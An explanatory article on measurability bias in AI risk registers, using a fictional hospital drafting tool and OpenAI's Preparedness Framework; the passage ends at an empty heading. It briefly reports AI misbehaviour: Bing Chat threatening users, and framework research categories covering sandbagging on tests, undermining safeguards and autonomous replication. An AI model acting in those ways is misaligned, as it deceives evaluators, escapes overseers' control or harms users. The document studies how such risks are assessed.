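# Measurability Bias in AI Risk Assessment: How to Find It and Correct It in a Risk Register

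## What measurability bias is and how a risk register works

Measurability bias is the tendency to give a risk more or less attention than its size and the scope for reducing it justify, because of how easy it is to measure. Any organisation that tracks risks can do this. AI makes it easy to do because engineers can test a model for some harms thousands of times overnight, while other harms appear only in how people behave around the model over months or years. A risk register is the list where an organisation records its risks, their scores, their owners and what it is doing about them, so it is the natural place to look for the bias.

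Suppose a hospital group uses an AI model to draft discharge letters, the summaries that go home with a patient and on to the family doctor. Its safety committee has two worries. The model may write down a wrong dose. And the doctors who sign the drafts may come to accept the model's account of each patient, stop looking for what it left out, and miss a diagnosis. For the first worry the hospital has a benchmark, meaning a fixed, reusable set of test items with a scoring rule: 1,000 old cases with the correct doses marked. For the second it has the word of two senior doctors who have noticed colleagues reading faster. Six months on, the register might look like this (the hospital and its figures are fictional):

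| Hazard | Likelihood | Severity | Evidence | Owner | Action | Review date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model writes a wrong dose into a letter | 20% a year | $500,000 | Benchmark: 4 wrong doses in 1,000 letters | Head of pharmacy | Software check on every dose, $60,000 | 1 March |
| Doctors over-rely on drafts | Unknown | Possibly high | Remarks by two senior doctors | Clinical staff | Monitor | |

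The committee had nothing to enter in the likelihood cell for the second risk, so its row dropped to the bottom of the list and the meeting ran out of time before reaching it, even though nobody had judged it to be the smaller risk.

### The columns

The layout above is a simplified version of a common one, with added columns for the evidence and the review date. *Integrating Cybersecurity and Enterprise Risk Management* (2025), guidance from the US standards institute NIST, sets out a twelve-column template for cybersecurity risks. Quinn, Ivy and colleagues (2025) note in a companion volume, *Identifying and Estimating Cybersecurity Risk for Enterprise Risk Management*, that a similar template would work for any type of risk.

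A hazard is a possible source of harm, whether or not anyone has estimated its size. Quinn and colleagues recommend writing it as cause and effect, stating what could go wrong, what weakness lets it happen and who or what is harmed. "Doctors over-rely on drafts" falls short because it doesn't say what goes wrong or who is harmed. A better entry is "A doctor signing forty AI drafts a shift overlooks an omitted scan result, and a patient goes home with an untreated cancer", which is specific enough for people to debate.

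A hazard becomes a risk once someone attaches a likelihood and a severity to it. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026), a survey of unsolved problems in managing the most capable general-purpose models, uses a similar definition from the international safety standard ISO/IEC Guide 51, which defines risk as the probability and severity of harm to people. The likelihood needs a period or a unit, because 20% a year and 20% per letter are very different claims. For severity, Quinn and colleagues point out that the first costs of a data breach are things like investigators, outside specialists and credit monitoring for customers, while later losses, such as lost trust and contracts that clients never renew, may be larger. If someone counts only the early costs, which come with invoices, measurability bias enters the severity estimate, a single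 cell of the register.

The NIST template has no evidence column. Assumptions and detailed analysis go into a separate "risk detail record", which keeps the register short. That is reasonable for a summary, but an executive who reads only the summary sees "20%" and cannot tell whether it came from a thousand test letters or a show of hands. NIST lets organisations add columns, and an evidence column is the most useful one for finding measurability bias because sorting by it groups the risks that have no test.

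The owner is the party who answers for the risk. "Clinical staff" is too broad an entry because it doesn't identify anyone to ask about what happened. The action column combines three of NIST's columns: the type of response, its cost and a description. NIST puts review dates in its detail record, next to the date of the last assessment. An untested risk probably needs a review date more than a tested one does, because each new version of the model prompts the hospital to rerun the dose benchmark and review that row, while nothing comparable prompts it to review the untested risk.

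### Expected loss, and a test for the bias

To compare two risks, multiply the probability of each harm by its size. The result is the expected loss. Suppose the committee had pressed its two senior doctors for figures on missed diagnoses, and they had settled, uneasily, on a 2% chance a year of a failure costing $5 million:

Wrong dose: 0.20 × $500,000 = $100,000 a year
Missed diagnosis: 0.02 × $5,000,000 = $100,000 a year

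NIST calls the product of likelihood and impact "exposure". Quinn and colleagues distinguish the loss from one occurrence from the total loss over a year, and they warn that a moderate weekly event can outweigh a major but rare one. A known weakness of expected loss is that it can be the same for frequent small losses and a rare catastrophe. A hospital that a $5 million loss would bankrupt has good reason to worry more about a rare loss of that size than about frequent small losses with the same expected total.

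An organisation can test for measurability bias by comparing two risks with equal expected loss and equal tractability (how much a given effort would reduce a risk). If the two get unequal attention, and the only relevant difference is that staff can measure one of them, the organisation has the bias. "Attention" here should mean things an auditor can count, meaning money, staff hours, minutes on the agenda and place in the ranking. The hospital fails this test if $60,000 would halve either of its risks, but it gives the dose check $60,000 and only writes "monitor" next to over-reliance.

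If nobody can measure the second risk, nobody knows that the two expected losses are equal, and the senior doctors' 2% could be off by a factor of ten in either direction. In practice, the test therefore has to be a thought experiment. If a benchmark for over-reliance appeared tomorrow and gave exactly the 2% that the doctors had guessed, the best estimate of the risk would not change. If the risk would move up the register anyway, its old position was partly due to the lack of a benchmark. Some of that move may be legitimate, since a manager who can measure a risk can also find out whether a fix worked. The bias is the part of the move that such reasons don't justify. It can also run the other way, when an unmeasured risk is ranked too high because nobody can show that it is small.

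### Where it gets in

Measurability bias can enter when people list hazards, run tests, act on results, score risks or allocate funding. Ziosi and colleagues describe an earlier stage, risk planning, in which an organisation decides which kinds of impact to emphasise and how to measure success. For example, a team that has promised its board a quarterly chart of error rates has already biased the register towards risks that error rates can measure.

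Quinn and colleagues observe that some stakeholders prefer a short register, and warn that a risk left off at the listing stage is missing from all the later analysis. A risk with no data behind it is the easiest to cut when somebody has to shorten the list. Testing then widens the gap in data between the risks that remain. A formal test of a defined set of systems can yield a specific count of problems, which helps staff fill in the likelihood column. A qualitative review prompts discussion, but Quinn and colleagues do not expect it to produce a highly specific number.

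The bias is subtler when an organization acts on results. NIST advises leaders to set limits on the risk they will tolerate, with measurable boundaries where possible, and to choose indicators that warn them as a boundary gets close. For example, email should never be down for more than five minutes during core hours. This advice works well for dose errors, because the committee can set a limit of, say, 5 in 1,000 and investigate when the score approaches it. But a doctor's spoken concern has no number to compare with a limit, so the hospital has an alarm for dose errors and none for the risk that worries the doctor.

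Likelihood and impact can't be multiplied into a score when they are recorded as "unknown" and "possibly high." Some people leave the cell blank and others enter a middling score so that the formula will run, and in both cases the rank reflects the missing data more than the risk. An entry's wording can also affect how people judge a risk. One of the sample entries that Quinn and colleagues give describes a software flaw that forces a major outage and extended rework of an enterprise's financial records. Another describes a ransomware attack that encrypts 112,000 patient records, disrupts operations for 48 hours and causes a $1.14 million primary loss. Most committees would probably take the second more seriously, though nothing in the two entries shows that it is worse. Sparse data don't necessarily rule out a numerical estimate. Quinn and colleagues quote IEC 31010, an international standard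 on risk assessment, which says that quantitative techniques generally need high-quality data but that the rigour of applying one can sometimes improve understanding even without it.

Executives may not see the full register when they decide on funding. In NIST's scheme, staff merge the registers from lower levels and condense them into a "risk profile", which US federal budget guidance defines as a prioritised inventory of the most significant risks rather than a complete one. Leaders allocate resources from this profile. They never see a risk that ranked low for lack of data, so nobody funds the study that would have supplied the data, and it is still missing the next year.

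### Where the idea comes from

This pattern is best known as the McNamara fallacy, after Robert McNamara, who ran Ford and then the US Department of Defense. Daniel Yankelovich, an American pollster and market researcher, coined the name in 1971 and described four steps. First, people measure whatever is easy to measure, which Yankelovich thought was fine as far as it goes. Second, they disregard what they can't measure, or give it an arbitrary number. Third, they presume that what is hard to measure can't be very important, which Yankelovich called "blindness". Fourth, they say that it doesn't exist, which he called "suicide".

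In a risk register, the steps correspond to scoring the risks that have benchmarks, leaving the others blank or making up scores for them, ranking those risks at the bottom, and deleting their rows. People often overlook that the second step includes made-up scores as well as blanks. Entering "3 out of 5" for over-reliance just to make the spreadsheet work therefore repeats the fallacy instead of correcting it. An estimate avoids the fallacy only if the person who made it can give reasons and a range.

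Today in Science History's *Daniel Yankelovich Quotes* traces the passage to page 26 of the magazine *Sales Management* for 15 November 1971. Yankelovich had used the material a month earlier in a speech, "The New Odds", to the Sales Executives Club of New York. *Role Conflict* (Nason and Armstrong, 1972) cites a Yankelovich speech to that club. The speech is usually dated 15 October 1971, which matches the archive record of another talk to the club, Zornow's *The Meaning of Marketing* (1971). Later writers tend to attach the name to McNamara's body counts in Vietnam. A reader's comment on the newsletter Sketchplanations says the article drew instead on McNamara's time at Ford, which would suit a marketing magazine, but a comment is weak evidence. The historian David Hackett Fischer had written about the idea before Yankelovich, in 1970, calling it a "quantitative fallacy".

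The idea of measurability bias also descends from a joke in which a policeman finds a drunk searching under a streetlight for something he dropped elsewhere, and the drunk explains that the light is better here. The oldest printed version known to O'Toole (2013), in *Joke*, a message to the American Dialect Society's mailing list, is from the *Boston Herald* of 24 May 1924. In it, a man who is not described as drunk crawls around Copley Square at about midnight, looking for a $2 bill he lost on Atlantic Avenue. A 1945 joke book quoted in the same mailing-list thread has a drunk hunting for a quarter under a lamppost. In a similar tale, Nasreddin, a figure of Middle Eastern folklore, loses a ring in a dark room and looks for it in the yard. Tradition puts Nasreddin in the 13th century, but the text O'Toole found comes from a 1989 book and the stories have changed over time, so the tale's age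 is unknown. The philosopher Abraham Kaplan brought the joke into the social sciences in 1964 as "the principle of the drunkard's search".

The joke is a little unfair as a picture of risk assessment. The man in Copley Square knows that he lost his money on Atlantic Avenue, but a safety committee seldom knows where its worst loss will come from. Starting with the risks that are easy to measure can therefore be sensible.

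### Goodhart's law and availability

People often confuse measurability bias with Goodhart's law. In 1975 the British economist Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once people use it for control. The popular version is that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. Suppose the hospital ties the AI vendor's fee to the dose benchmark. The vendor tunes the model on those 1,000 cases and the score improves, but wrong doses appear in new letters as often as before. This is Goodhart's law making the score in the tested row unreliable, whereas measurability bias draws attention away from the row that has no test. The remedies also differ, since a fresh, secret set of test cases would repair the dose score but do nothing about doctors who have stopped reading.

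The availability heuristic is the tendency to judge events more likely when they come easily to mind. Quinn and colleagues list it among four biases for risk managers to avoid, along with overconfidence, groupthink and following trends, but they do not list measurability bias. For example, after a week of news stories about a chatbot that invented court cases, the hospital committee might move "model makes up references" to the top of its register, although discharge letters contain no references. The risk moves up because the stories are vivid, not because anyone has measured it. The two biases can have opposite effects, since a frightening story can draw attention to an untested hazard that measurability bias would lead the committee to neglect. Quinn and colleagues recommend countering availability with detailed and realistic analysis of the threat's actual probability. They are right,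 but a committee that takes this to mean "no data, no discussion" will replace availability bias with measurability bias.

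## When ranking by measurability is a bias and when it is sensible

A committee often has good reasons to ask for data before it discusses a risk. But some of the pressures that push measurable risks up a register are unrelated to how much harm the risks could do, and a reviewer who knows those pressures can better judge a particular ranking.

### Why measurable risks rise

A number is easier to defend to outsiders than a judgement is. The historian Theodore Porter explained in *Trust in Numbers* (1995) that officials turn to strict numerical rules when other people distrust their judgement. His *Statistics, Social Science, and the Culture of Objectivity* (1996) gives the example of the US Army Corps of Engineers, which builds dams and flood defences. A 1936 law let the Corps build a flood-control project only if the estimated benefits exceeded the costs. Power companies and railways, which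 saw public dams and canals as unfair competition, sent people to congressional hearings to challenge the estimates. They asked how the Corps sampled freight traffic and what interest rates it assumed. They won few of these disputes, but they made it very hard for the engineers to rely on professional judgement, and the Corps's methods became steadily more formal.

The hospital's safety committee is in a similar position. If an insurer asks why it spent $60,000 on dose errors, the head of pharmacy can point to 4 wrong doses in 1,000 letters. Anyone who had spent the money on over-reliance could cite only the impressions of two colleagues. If Porter is right, the preference for numbers should be strongest in risk teams that are new or have little standing, because other people are least likely to take their judgement on trust.

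The pull doesn't depend on having an audience, though. In 1971 the legal scholar Laurence Tribe warned of the "dwarfing of soft variables", meaning that a hard figure tends to push out considerations that matter as much but are difficult to count. Tribe was attacking a proposal by a lawyer and a statistician, Michael Finkelstein and William Fairley, to have jurors combine evidence using Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for updating a probability. In their invented murder case, the police find a palm print like the defendant's on the knife, and only one person in a thousand has such a print. Assume that a guilty defendant would certainly have left it. A juror who had put the chance of guilt at 25% would then calculate:

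0.25 ÷ (0.25 + 0.75 × 0.001) = 99.7%

The 0.001 is the chance of finding such a print if the defendant is innocent. Tribe noticed that it allows only for coincidence. The killer might have planted the defendant's own knife, but that possibility was hard to fit into the formula and was left out. If there is a 5% chance of it, the 0.001 becomes 0.051, and the chance that the defendant is innocent rises from 0.3% to 13%. In *Seven Deadly Sins of Straining the Constitution Through a Pseudo-Scientific Sieve*, Tribe (1984) later accused the US Supreme Court of making a related mistake by weighing the tangible effects of government practices and leaving out the intangible ones.

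*Does counting change what counts?* (Chang, Kirgios and colleagues, 2024) reports 21 experiments on this effect, with more than 23,000 people in total. In one of them, 2,000 participants chose which of two software engineers to promote. One was more likely to advance, and the other was more likely to stay with the company. When the chance of advancing appeared as a percentage and the chance of staying appeared in words, 44.2% chose the engineer more likely to advance. With the formats swapped, 21.8% did. The share was 27.9% when both chances appeared as percentages and 32.7% when both appeared in words, a difference small enough to be chance. Participants could see a key that translated the words into percentages ("almost certain" meant 95%), so they had the same information in every format.

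The researchers attribute the effect to numbers being easy to compare. It shrank when they used figures that were harder to compare, such as 23/92 and 51/68. It was stronger in people who felt comfortable with numbers, so risk committees may be especially prone to it. A register differs somewhat from these experiments, since it may lack numbers for a whole row and a real figure often carries more information than a phrase. Still, the hospital's register puts numbers next to words, which is the format that distorted choices most.

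Research produces a similar imbalance before any committee meets. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) describes benchmarks as the main scaffolding of progress in AI research. With a benchmark, a researcher can run a new method overnight and publish the improvement, whereas studying how drafting tools change doctors' habits takes months in a hospital, and the result may not hold in the next one. A committee looking for published evidence will therefore tend to find more on the hazards that already had a metric. Some critics say that AI alignment researchers also favor problems that are easier to study.

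Employers face a similar problem when they can measure only some parts of a job. The economists Holmström and Milgrom analysed it in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991). If a factory pays workers by the item and can't easily check quality, they make more items but of lower quality. Holmström's remedy, in a talk that MIT Sloan reported, was to weaken the incentive. For example, a teacher on a fixed salary has less reason to neglect creativity for the sake of test scores.

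*Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (2023), a study based on interviews with 25 people at technology companies, describes the same pressure in AI. Product teams worked towards "North Star" metrics, the main figures that guide a company's decisions. One intern's job was to find evidence of real-world harm concrete enough to prove that the company would lose more money by leaving its platform alone than by slowing it down. The intern never saw evidence that strong, and without it the company kept pursuing engagement by default. When ethics staff recommended tools for checking how a model treats different groups, engineers asked whether the pass mark was 80% or 85%, and often there wasn't one. The sample is small, and many people the researchers approached declined to talk, so the study can't show how common any of this is.

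A metric can also draw attention to a neglected hazard. *Minimum Viable Ethics* (2024) reports that once companies built fairness and toxicity metrics into the software they used to compare product versions, testing for these problems became normal for engineers. That is an improvement, but a hazard that nobody can turn into a metric then gets even less attention by comparison.

### The case for measurable risks

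If the hospital installs its dose check, staff can run the 1,000 letters again and see whether the errors have gone. The first run had only 4 errors, so a fall to 2 could easily be luck, and the benchmark is better at confirming large improvements. If the hospital instead trains doctors to read drafts more carefully, it has no comparable way to find out whether the training had any effect.

Measurement also catches false alarms. If 1,000 letters written with AI contain four wrong doses, and 1,000 letters that doctors wrote themselves contain seven, the AI has probably not made wrong doses more common. *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* (Bommasani, Arora and colleagues, September 2024) recommended this kind of comparison for AI generally. It used the term "marginal risk" for the additional risk from AI models compared with existing technologies such as search engines. A committee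 can't clear an unmeasured risk this way, so if it ranks every untested worry high, its register will fill up with worries it can never remove.

Evidence matters most when a response is expensive or hard to reverse. During the debate over SB 1047, a California bill on the safety of advanced AI that the governor later vetoed, Bommasani and colleagues argued that the evidence of risk behind any "highly committal policy" should meet "a high evidentiary standard". They reasoned that major laws passed without a clear understanding of the risks may do more harm than good.

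In the meantime, they wanted research on everything from scams to extreme risks, more disclosure by developers, and an early-warning system that would combine laboratory tests with reports of real-world harm. They also proposed a blueprint that would match possible conditions, such as a specific model capability or a demonstrated harm, with policy responses. That way, people who disagree about how likely a large AI-assisted cyberattack is could still agree on what to do if models became able to carry one out.

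In July 2025 the same seventeen people and three new colleagues put more weight on producing evidence. They acknowledged that demands for evidence have sometimes been used to justify inaction, and cited the tobacco industry's use of inconclusive studies. They also pointed out that fields differ in what they accept as evidence. Health policy relies on randomised trials and observational data, while economic policy also uses theory. They wrote that scams, biased outputs and privacy violations were already causing harm, whereas the evidence on AI-enabled biological attacks and loss of control was partial and experts disagreed. They treated that disagreement as a reason to gather evidence faster, by encouraging tests before release, monitoring harms afterwards and protecting outside researchers from legal action.

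### When the evidence itself is skewed

Casper and colleagues object that a high standard of evidence affects risks unequally, because some are much harder to study than others. Their clearest example is social bias in language models. Explicit bias, such as a harmful statement about an ethnic group, is usually easy to spot, and developers can fairly easily train a model not to express it. Models trained this way still show implicit bias in the words and associations they use for different people. A hospital that tested its model only for insults might find none, yet the letters it writes with the model could still give less weight to one group's pain than to another's.

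The example is also mildly encouraging. People know about implicit bias in these models because researchers designed tests that could detect it, so a risk that is hard to measure now may become easier to measure later.

Evidence can also be missing because companies choose not to record or publish it. In 2023 Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened some of its users. Casper and colleagues note that the company patched the problem but never published a report on what had gone wrong. They also quote legal guidance that warns companies against putting dangers in writing, because an opposing lawyer may get hold of the document. A risk register is such a document, so a company's lawyers may well prefer that it list fewer risks.

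Casper and colleagues propose starting with rules that produce evidence. They distinguish substantive regulation, which limits what developers can do with their systems, from process regulation, which limits how they do it. In the food industry, a ban on an ingredient is substantive regulation, and a requirement to print nutrition facts is process regulation. Thin evidence may justify delaying the ban, but it is a poor reason to delay the label, because the label gives people information they lack. Casper and colleagues list fifteen process goals for AI, including registration of advanced models, independent risk assessments, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers. They found that in February 2025, only the EU, out of seven jurisdictions, fully required developers to monitor and report on how people were using their models and with what effects. A harm that no laboratory test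 can catch would be most likely to appear in those reports.

Parts of this argument are weaker than others. The historical cases (tobacco, acid rain, the ozone layer and climate change) are all warnings that turned out to be right, so they can't show how often early warnings are wrong. Casper and colleagues also call the risk of some unnecessary paperwork practically negligible without estimating its cost. They criticise the 2024 statement because five of its seventeen signatories had industry ties that it didn't disclose, which is a fair complaint but doesn't show that the statement's reasoning is wrong.

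Both sides think that current understanding of AI risks is poor, and both want more disclosure, monitoring and incident reporting. Casper and colleagues accept that limited understanding can be a "legitimate (but not necessarily decisive)" argument for postponing substantive rules. The two sides disagree more about how much evidence a modest rule needs. For example, some AI rules apply only to models trained with more than a set amount of computing power, and Bommasani and colleagues complained in 2024 that no solid evidence supported the thresholds chosen. Casper and colleagues agree that computing power can be a poor proxy for danger, but think it is good enough for deciding who has to register.

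Transformer, a publication that covers AI policy, pointed out that the proposed blueprint closely resembles an "if-then commitment", a promise to apply certain safeguards once a model has a certain capability. The safeguards impose no burden until there is evidence of the capability, and nobody has to wait for a catastrophe to get that evidence. This works well for speculative risks that people can test for, but it doesn't help with untested ones, because without a test nobody will know when a model has the capability. OpenAI has even made "measurable" one of its criteria for the risks it tracks.

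A risk committee can apply the distinction between substantive and process rules. It should require strong evidence before withdrawing the drafting tool from every ward, but far less before asking a senior doctor to compare fifty signed letters a month with the patients' charts. That check is cheap and easy to stop, and it would provide the first data for the empty likelihood cell.

### The opposite complaint

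Many people who work on AI's present harms think attention is skewed the other way, towards catastrophes that nobody has observed. The best-known statement of this view is a 2023 editorial in *Nature*, which *Big bang, low bar* quotes and disputes. The editors wanted less talk of a future AI doomsday and more serious discussion of the risks AI already poses. According to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, the UK House of Lords took a similar view, calling the apocalyptic fears exaggerated and saying they must not distract policymakers, though it didn't rule out catastrophe.

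Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, set out a fuller version of the complaint before testing it. According to this complaint, existential risks, those that threaten humanity as a whole, are largely speculative. Talking about them is said to draw attention away from harms that people can already document, such as biased decisions and deepfake pornography, which suits technology companies. The complaint has some merit for a risk register, because a catastrophe with an enormous severity score can outrank everything else indefinitely if nobody can show that its probability is tiny.

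Hoes and Gilardi ran three preregistered online experiments with 10,800 people to test whether warnings about AI's existential risks distract from its immediate harms. They recruited 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. Some participants read five headlines with short lead texts about AI's existential risks. Others read about its immediate risks or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. Across the studies, participants rated how capable AI was of causing each type of harm, how likely the harm was within ten years and how large its impact would be. If the warnings were a distraction, the headlines about existential risks should have lowered the ratings for immediate harms.

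On the whole, the doomsday headlines didn't distract participants from immediate harms. They raised the rating of AI's capability to cause existential harm by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and by 0.25 in the third. They also raised the rating of its capability to cause immediate harm, by 0.18 and 0.12, although the second of these increases was not significant after correction for the number of hypotheses tested. One result from the second study did point towards distraction. The headlines lowered the rated impact of immediate harms by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale, which narrowly missed significance after correction. The third and largest study found no such drop.

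This is fairly good evidence that reading about extinction doesn't make people care less about deepfakes. It is weaker evidence about budgets, because a participant can worry more about both kinds of harm at once, but a committee can't spend the same $60,000 on both. The experiments also tested the effect of five headlines, and years of news coverage may have a different effect.

The public doesn't seem to need much persuading about present harms. In the third study, participants rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones, and the two as roughly equal in impact. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people and report that concern about AI rises when the subject is close to home, such as jobs, relationships or mental health. Trippenbach and Scala work for the Seismic Foundation, an advocacy group, but their finding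 fits with Hoes and Gilardi's. Neither study looked at how companies or governments divide their money, where distraction would do the most damage.

People who make this complaint also tend to conflate "present" with "measured". Doctors may be over-relying on AI drafts today, but the hospital has no test for it. Several developers test their models for help with biological weapons, although an AI-assisted biological attack is still mainly a fear about the future. People who think present harms get too little attention may therefore face the same bias as people who think catastrophes get too little.

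### A check for the whole register

A reviewer can extend the thought experiment about a benchmark for over-reliance to every row by asking whether the ranking would change if every risk had an equally good test. If it would, the next question is whether tractability is the reason.

The committee can try this by asking someone who doesn't vote on the ranking to copy the register, put every likelihood and severity into the same format, and delete the evidence column. Members then rank the copy as if a good test supported each row, and compare the result with the official ranking. The figures should be the committee's own best estimates, with ranges, so that imagining the tests doesn't make any risk seem more or less serious. The committee already relies on such estimates whenever it ranks anything, though some researchers doubt that they mean much. Using a single format matters because mixing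 numbers and words shifted people's choices in Chang and colleagues' promotion experiment.

If the order stays the same, measurability probably isn't driving it. Suppose instead that over-reliance climbs from the bottom of the list to level with dose errors, because the committee's best estimate for each is a loss of $100,000 a year. The next step is to ask what the same money would achieve against each risk. The dose check costs $60,000 once and would halve the loss from wrong doses. For over-reliance, the best idea is a $60,000 change to the software, so that doctors have to open a patient's latest scan results before they can sign. The committee thinks this would also halve the loss if it works. But without a test, staff might not notice a flaw in the design and correct it, so the committee gives it only a 70% chance of working:

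Dose check: 0.5 × $100,000 = $50,000 saved a year  
Signing change: 0.7 × 0.5 × $100,000 = $35,000 saved a year

If the hospital has only $60,000, it should buy the dose check, and that choice isn't biased. But if it normally funds any safety measure that pays for itself within two years, both measures qualify, since the dose check would do so in about 14 months and the signing change in about 21. If the hospital still funds the dose check and writes "monitor" next to the signing change, tractability no longer explains the difference.

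Tractability is also an easy excuse. Someone who says that nothing can be done about over-reliance may mean only that nobody could prove a fix had worked. The committee should ask that person to name the best available fix and explain why it would probably fail. *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* describes companies that had ethics staff spend time trying to measure outcomes that might not be measurable, when the staff could have been putting in place practices that were likely to help.

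The same check can reveal a risk that is ranked too high, such as a feared catastrophe that drops down the list when members use their own best estimates. If members' estimates of a risk differ by a factor of ten, they should rank it once at each end of the range. If it comes top at one end and bottom at the other, investigating the risk is more useful than arguing further about its rank.

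## Listing hazards that have no test

Re-ranking a register only affects the hazards already on it. An organisation's entry rule sets the conditions a hazard must meet to be added. Most safety committees have never written theirs down, but OpenAI has, and its rule requires hazards to be measurable.

### OpenAI's five criteria

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets out how the company prepares for model capabilities that could cause severe harm, meaning thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. A capability becomes a "Tracked Category" if the risk it creates meets five criteria, which OpenAI based partly on a similar framework from Meta. The interpretations in the right-hand column below are not OpenAI's.

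| Criterion | What it requires | What it tends to keep out |
|---|---|---|
| Plausible | Someone can identify a causal path from frontier AI to severe harm | Hazards that nobody has traced yet |
| Measurable | OpenAI can build or adopt a test of capabilities that closely track the potential for harm | Hazards that depend more on how people use a model than on what it can do |
| Severe | A plausible scenario reaches the threshold for deaths, injuries or damage | Harms without a body count or a price |
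| Net new | Nobody could do the same thing, at that scale or cost, with the tools of about 2021 | Old harms that AI makes somewhat worse |
| Instantaneous or irremediable | People feel the harm at once, or no feasible remedy exists | Slow harms that someone could still reverse |

Under the second criterion, a risk is measurable if OpenAI "can construct or adopt capability evaluations" for abilities that "closely track the potential for the severe harm". Because of the word "can", a risk could meet this criterion even if nobody has built the test yet. But OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), the announcement that accompanied the document, describes the Tracked Categories as areas "where we have mature evaluations and ongoing safeguards", which is a much stricter standard.

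The definition also concerns only what a model is able to do. Ability is a proxy, measured in place of the harm itself. This proxy is sensible for biological weapons, where the fear is that a model could guide a novice through making one, but it would be a bad one for over-reliance at the hospital, because a more able model would do better on every test and give doctors less reason to check its drafts.

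Once a hazard is on the tracked list, OpenAI runs automated tests for it before every covered release, and the Safety Advisory Group, a group of senior staff, reviews the results. If a model reaches the "High" threshold in a Tracked Category, OpenAI may not deploy it until safeguards sufficiently minimise the risk. A model that reaches the "Critical" threshold also needs safeguards during development.

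A second list, the Research Categories, is for capabilities that could contribute to severe harm but don't meet the criteria. Some of them need more work before anyone can measure them rigorously. Others aren't dangerous on their own but could weaken the safeguards against a tracked risk. The list has five entries:

- long-range autonomy
- sandbagging, which means deliberately underperforming on tests
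- autonomous replication and adaptation
- undermining safeguards
- nuclear and radiological threats

For these hazards, OpenAI promises to develop threat models (accounts of how the harm could happen), work on better tests and publish summaries where feasible. The hazards have no High or Critical thresholds of their own.

### What happened to nuclear risk and persuasion

The first version of the framework (OpenAI, 2023) tracked four categories: cybersecurity, persuasion, model autonomy, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) threats. OpenAI rated each from "low" to "critical" and could deploy a model only if it scored "medium" or below after mitigations. In April 2025 OpenAI moved nuclear and radiological threats to the research list and removed persuasion from the framework.

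OpenAI explained that much of the knowledge needed to build nuclear weapons is classified, and that a builder would also need fissile material and specialised equipment. It concluded that nuclear weapons development "cannot be fully studied outside a classified context". It still trains its models to refuse dangerous questions about building weapons, and it tests whether they do. In the same passage, it judged nuclear risks likely to be of "substantially greater severity" and said it would therefore prioritise research on them. The comparison seems to be with radiological weapons, which the passage also discusses, so it doesn't show that OpenAI thought nuclear risk was worse than the risks it kept on the tracked list.

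OpenAI also considered how hard it is to get fissile material, which makes an attack less likely whatever a model knows. That is a fair reason to rank the risk lower. But if the US government gave OpenAI a good classified test, the main stated obstacle to tracking the risk would be gone, even though fissile material would be just as hard to get. The risk's ranking therefore depends partly on the lack of a test.

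OpenAI kept chemical weapons on its tracked list, although it said that it would give priority to biological tests and use the results as indicators for the whole category. So a hazard can be tracked using tests for a related hazard. Biological tests probably wouldn't be useful for assessing nuclear weapons risk, but the example shows that the rule is somewhat flexible.

OpenAI gave different reasons for removing persuasion. It said persuasion risks didn't fit the criteria, citing its definition of severe harm, and that many of them call for remedies across society. It said it would deal with them through its published rules for model behaviour, limits on political campaigning with its tools, and investigations of misuse. It also supported bills in Florida and California on tracing the origin of AI content.

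Measurability alone does not explain this change. In 2023 OpenAI had a four-level scale for persuasion, ranging from a model about as persuasive as a low-quality article to one that could get almost anyone to act against their natural interest. OpenAI called its thresholds speculative, but it evidently expected to be able to test for them. The argument about remedies concerns tractability. If laws and content labels would prevent most of the harm, holding back one company's model may achieve little.

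The severity definition deserves more suspicion because it counts only deaths, grave injuries and dollars. A campaign of AI-written lies could decide a national election without an analyst being able to give a defensible figure for the harm in any of those units. Such a harm can fail a severity test because it is hard to count, so the definition can also introduce measurability bias.

Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Measurement challenges in AI catastrophic risk governance and safety frameworks*, found a related gap in the 2023 version of Anthropic's safety policy, which defined a catastrophe as large-scale devastation "directly caused by an AI model". This definition leaves out harms to which AI contributes indirectly, such as misinformation that slowly destroys trust in democratic institutions, and harms that build up across many models, each below the threshold. Kasirzadeh suggested simulating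 how models interact and tracing longer causal chains, but conceded that neither method might predict much. OpenAI's fifth criterion probably excludes many of the same harms, since they are rarely immediate or clearly beyond remedy.

The framework still covers parts of the old persuasion category under other names. In 2023, that category included tests for deception and for social engineering (tricking people into giving up access or information). Deception now comes under "undermining safeguards", and social engineering under "long-range autonomy". No category now covers mass political persuasion. A "high" score for it would have blocked a release in 2023, but since April 2025 no persuasion score can block one under the framework.

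### The case for a separate research list

In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the newsletter writer thezvi complained that OpenAI was downgrading and excluding key risk areas. But the research list has a reasonable defence. If OpenAI had kept nuclear risk on the tracked list without a usable test, its staff would have had to make up a score before every release. The research list keeps the hazard on record and commits the company to working on the missing test.

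Some entries on OpenAI's list also come with a response that doesn't depend on perfect measurement. If a model can sandbag, for instance, OpenAI may assume a conservative upper limit on what the model could do if it were trying. For nuclear threats, OpenAI plans to strengthen safeguards in consultation with the US government.

The weak point is that OpenAI reviews the research list "periodically" but set no date by which a category must have a test or get safeguards without one. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published on 17 November, covers the same three Tracked Categories that the company announced nineteen months earlier: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. None of the five entries on the research list had become a Tracked Category. The research may have been harder than OpenAI expected, or the threat models may have turned out weak. Without a deadline,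 an outsider can't tell either of these from neglect.

The framework may change soon. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) called for a broader approach that "extends beyond the current Preparedness Framework". It did so in August 2026, after an incident involving the AI platform Hugging Face and early signs that a coming model might be "Critical" for cybersecurity. The changes it describes mostly concern monitoring, security and alignment during training, and it doesn't mention the criteria for entry.

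### How manipulation got back on the list

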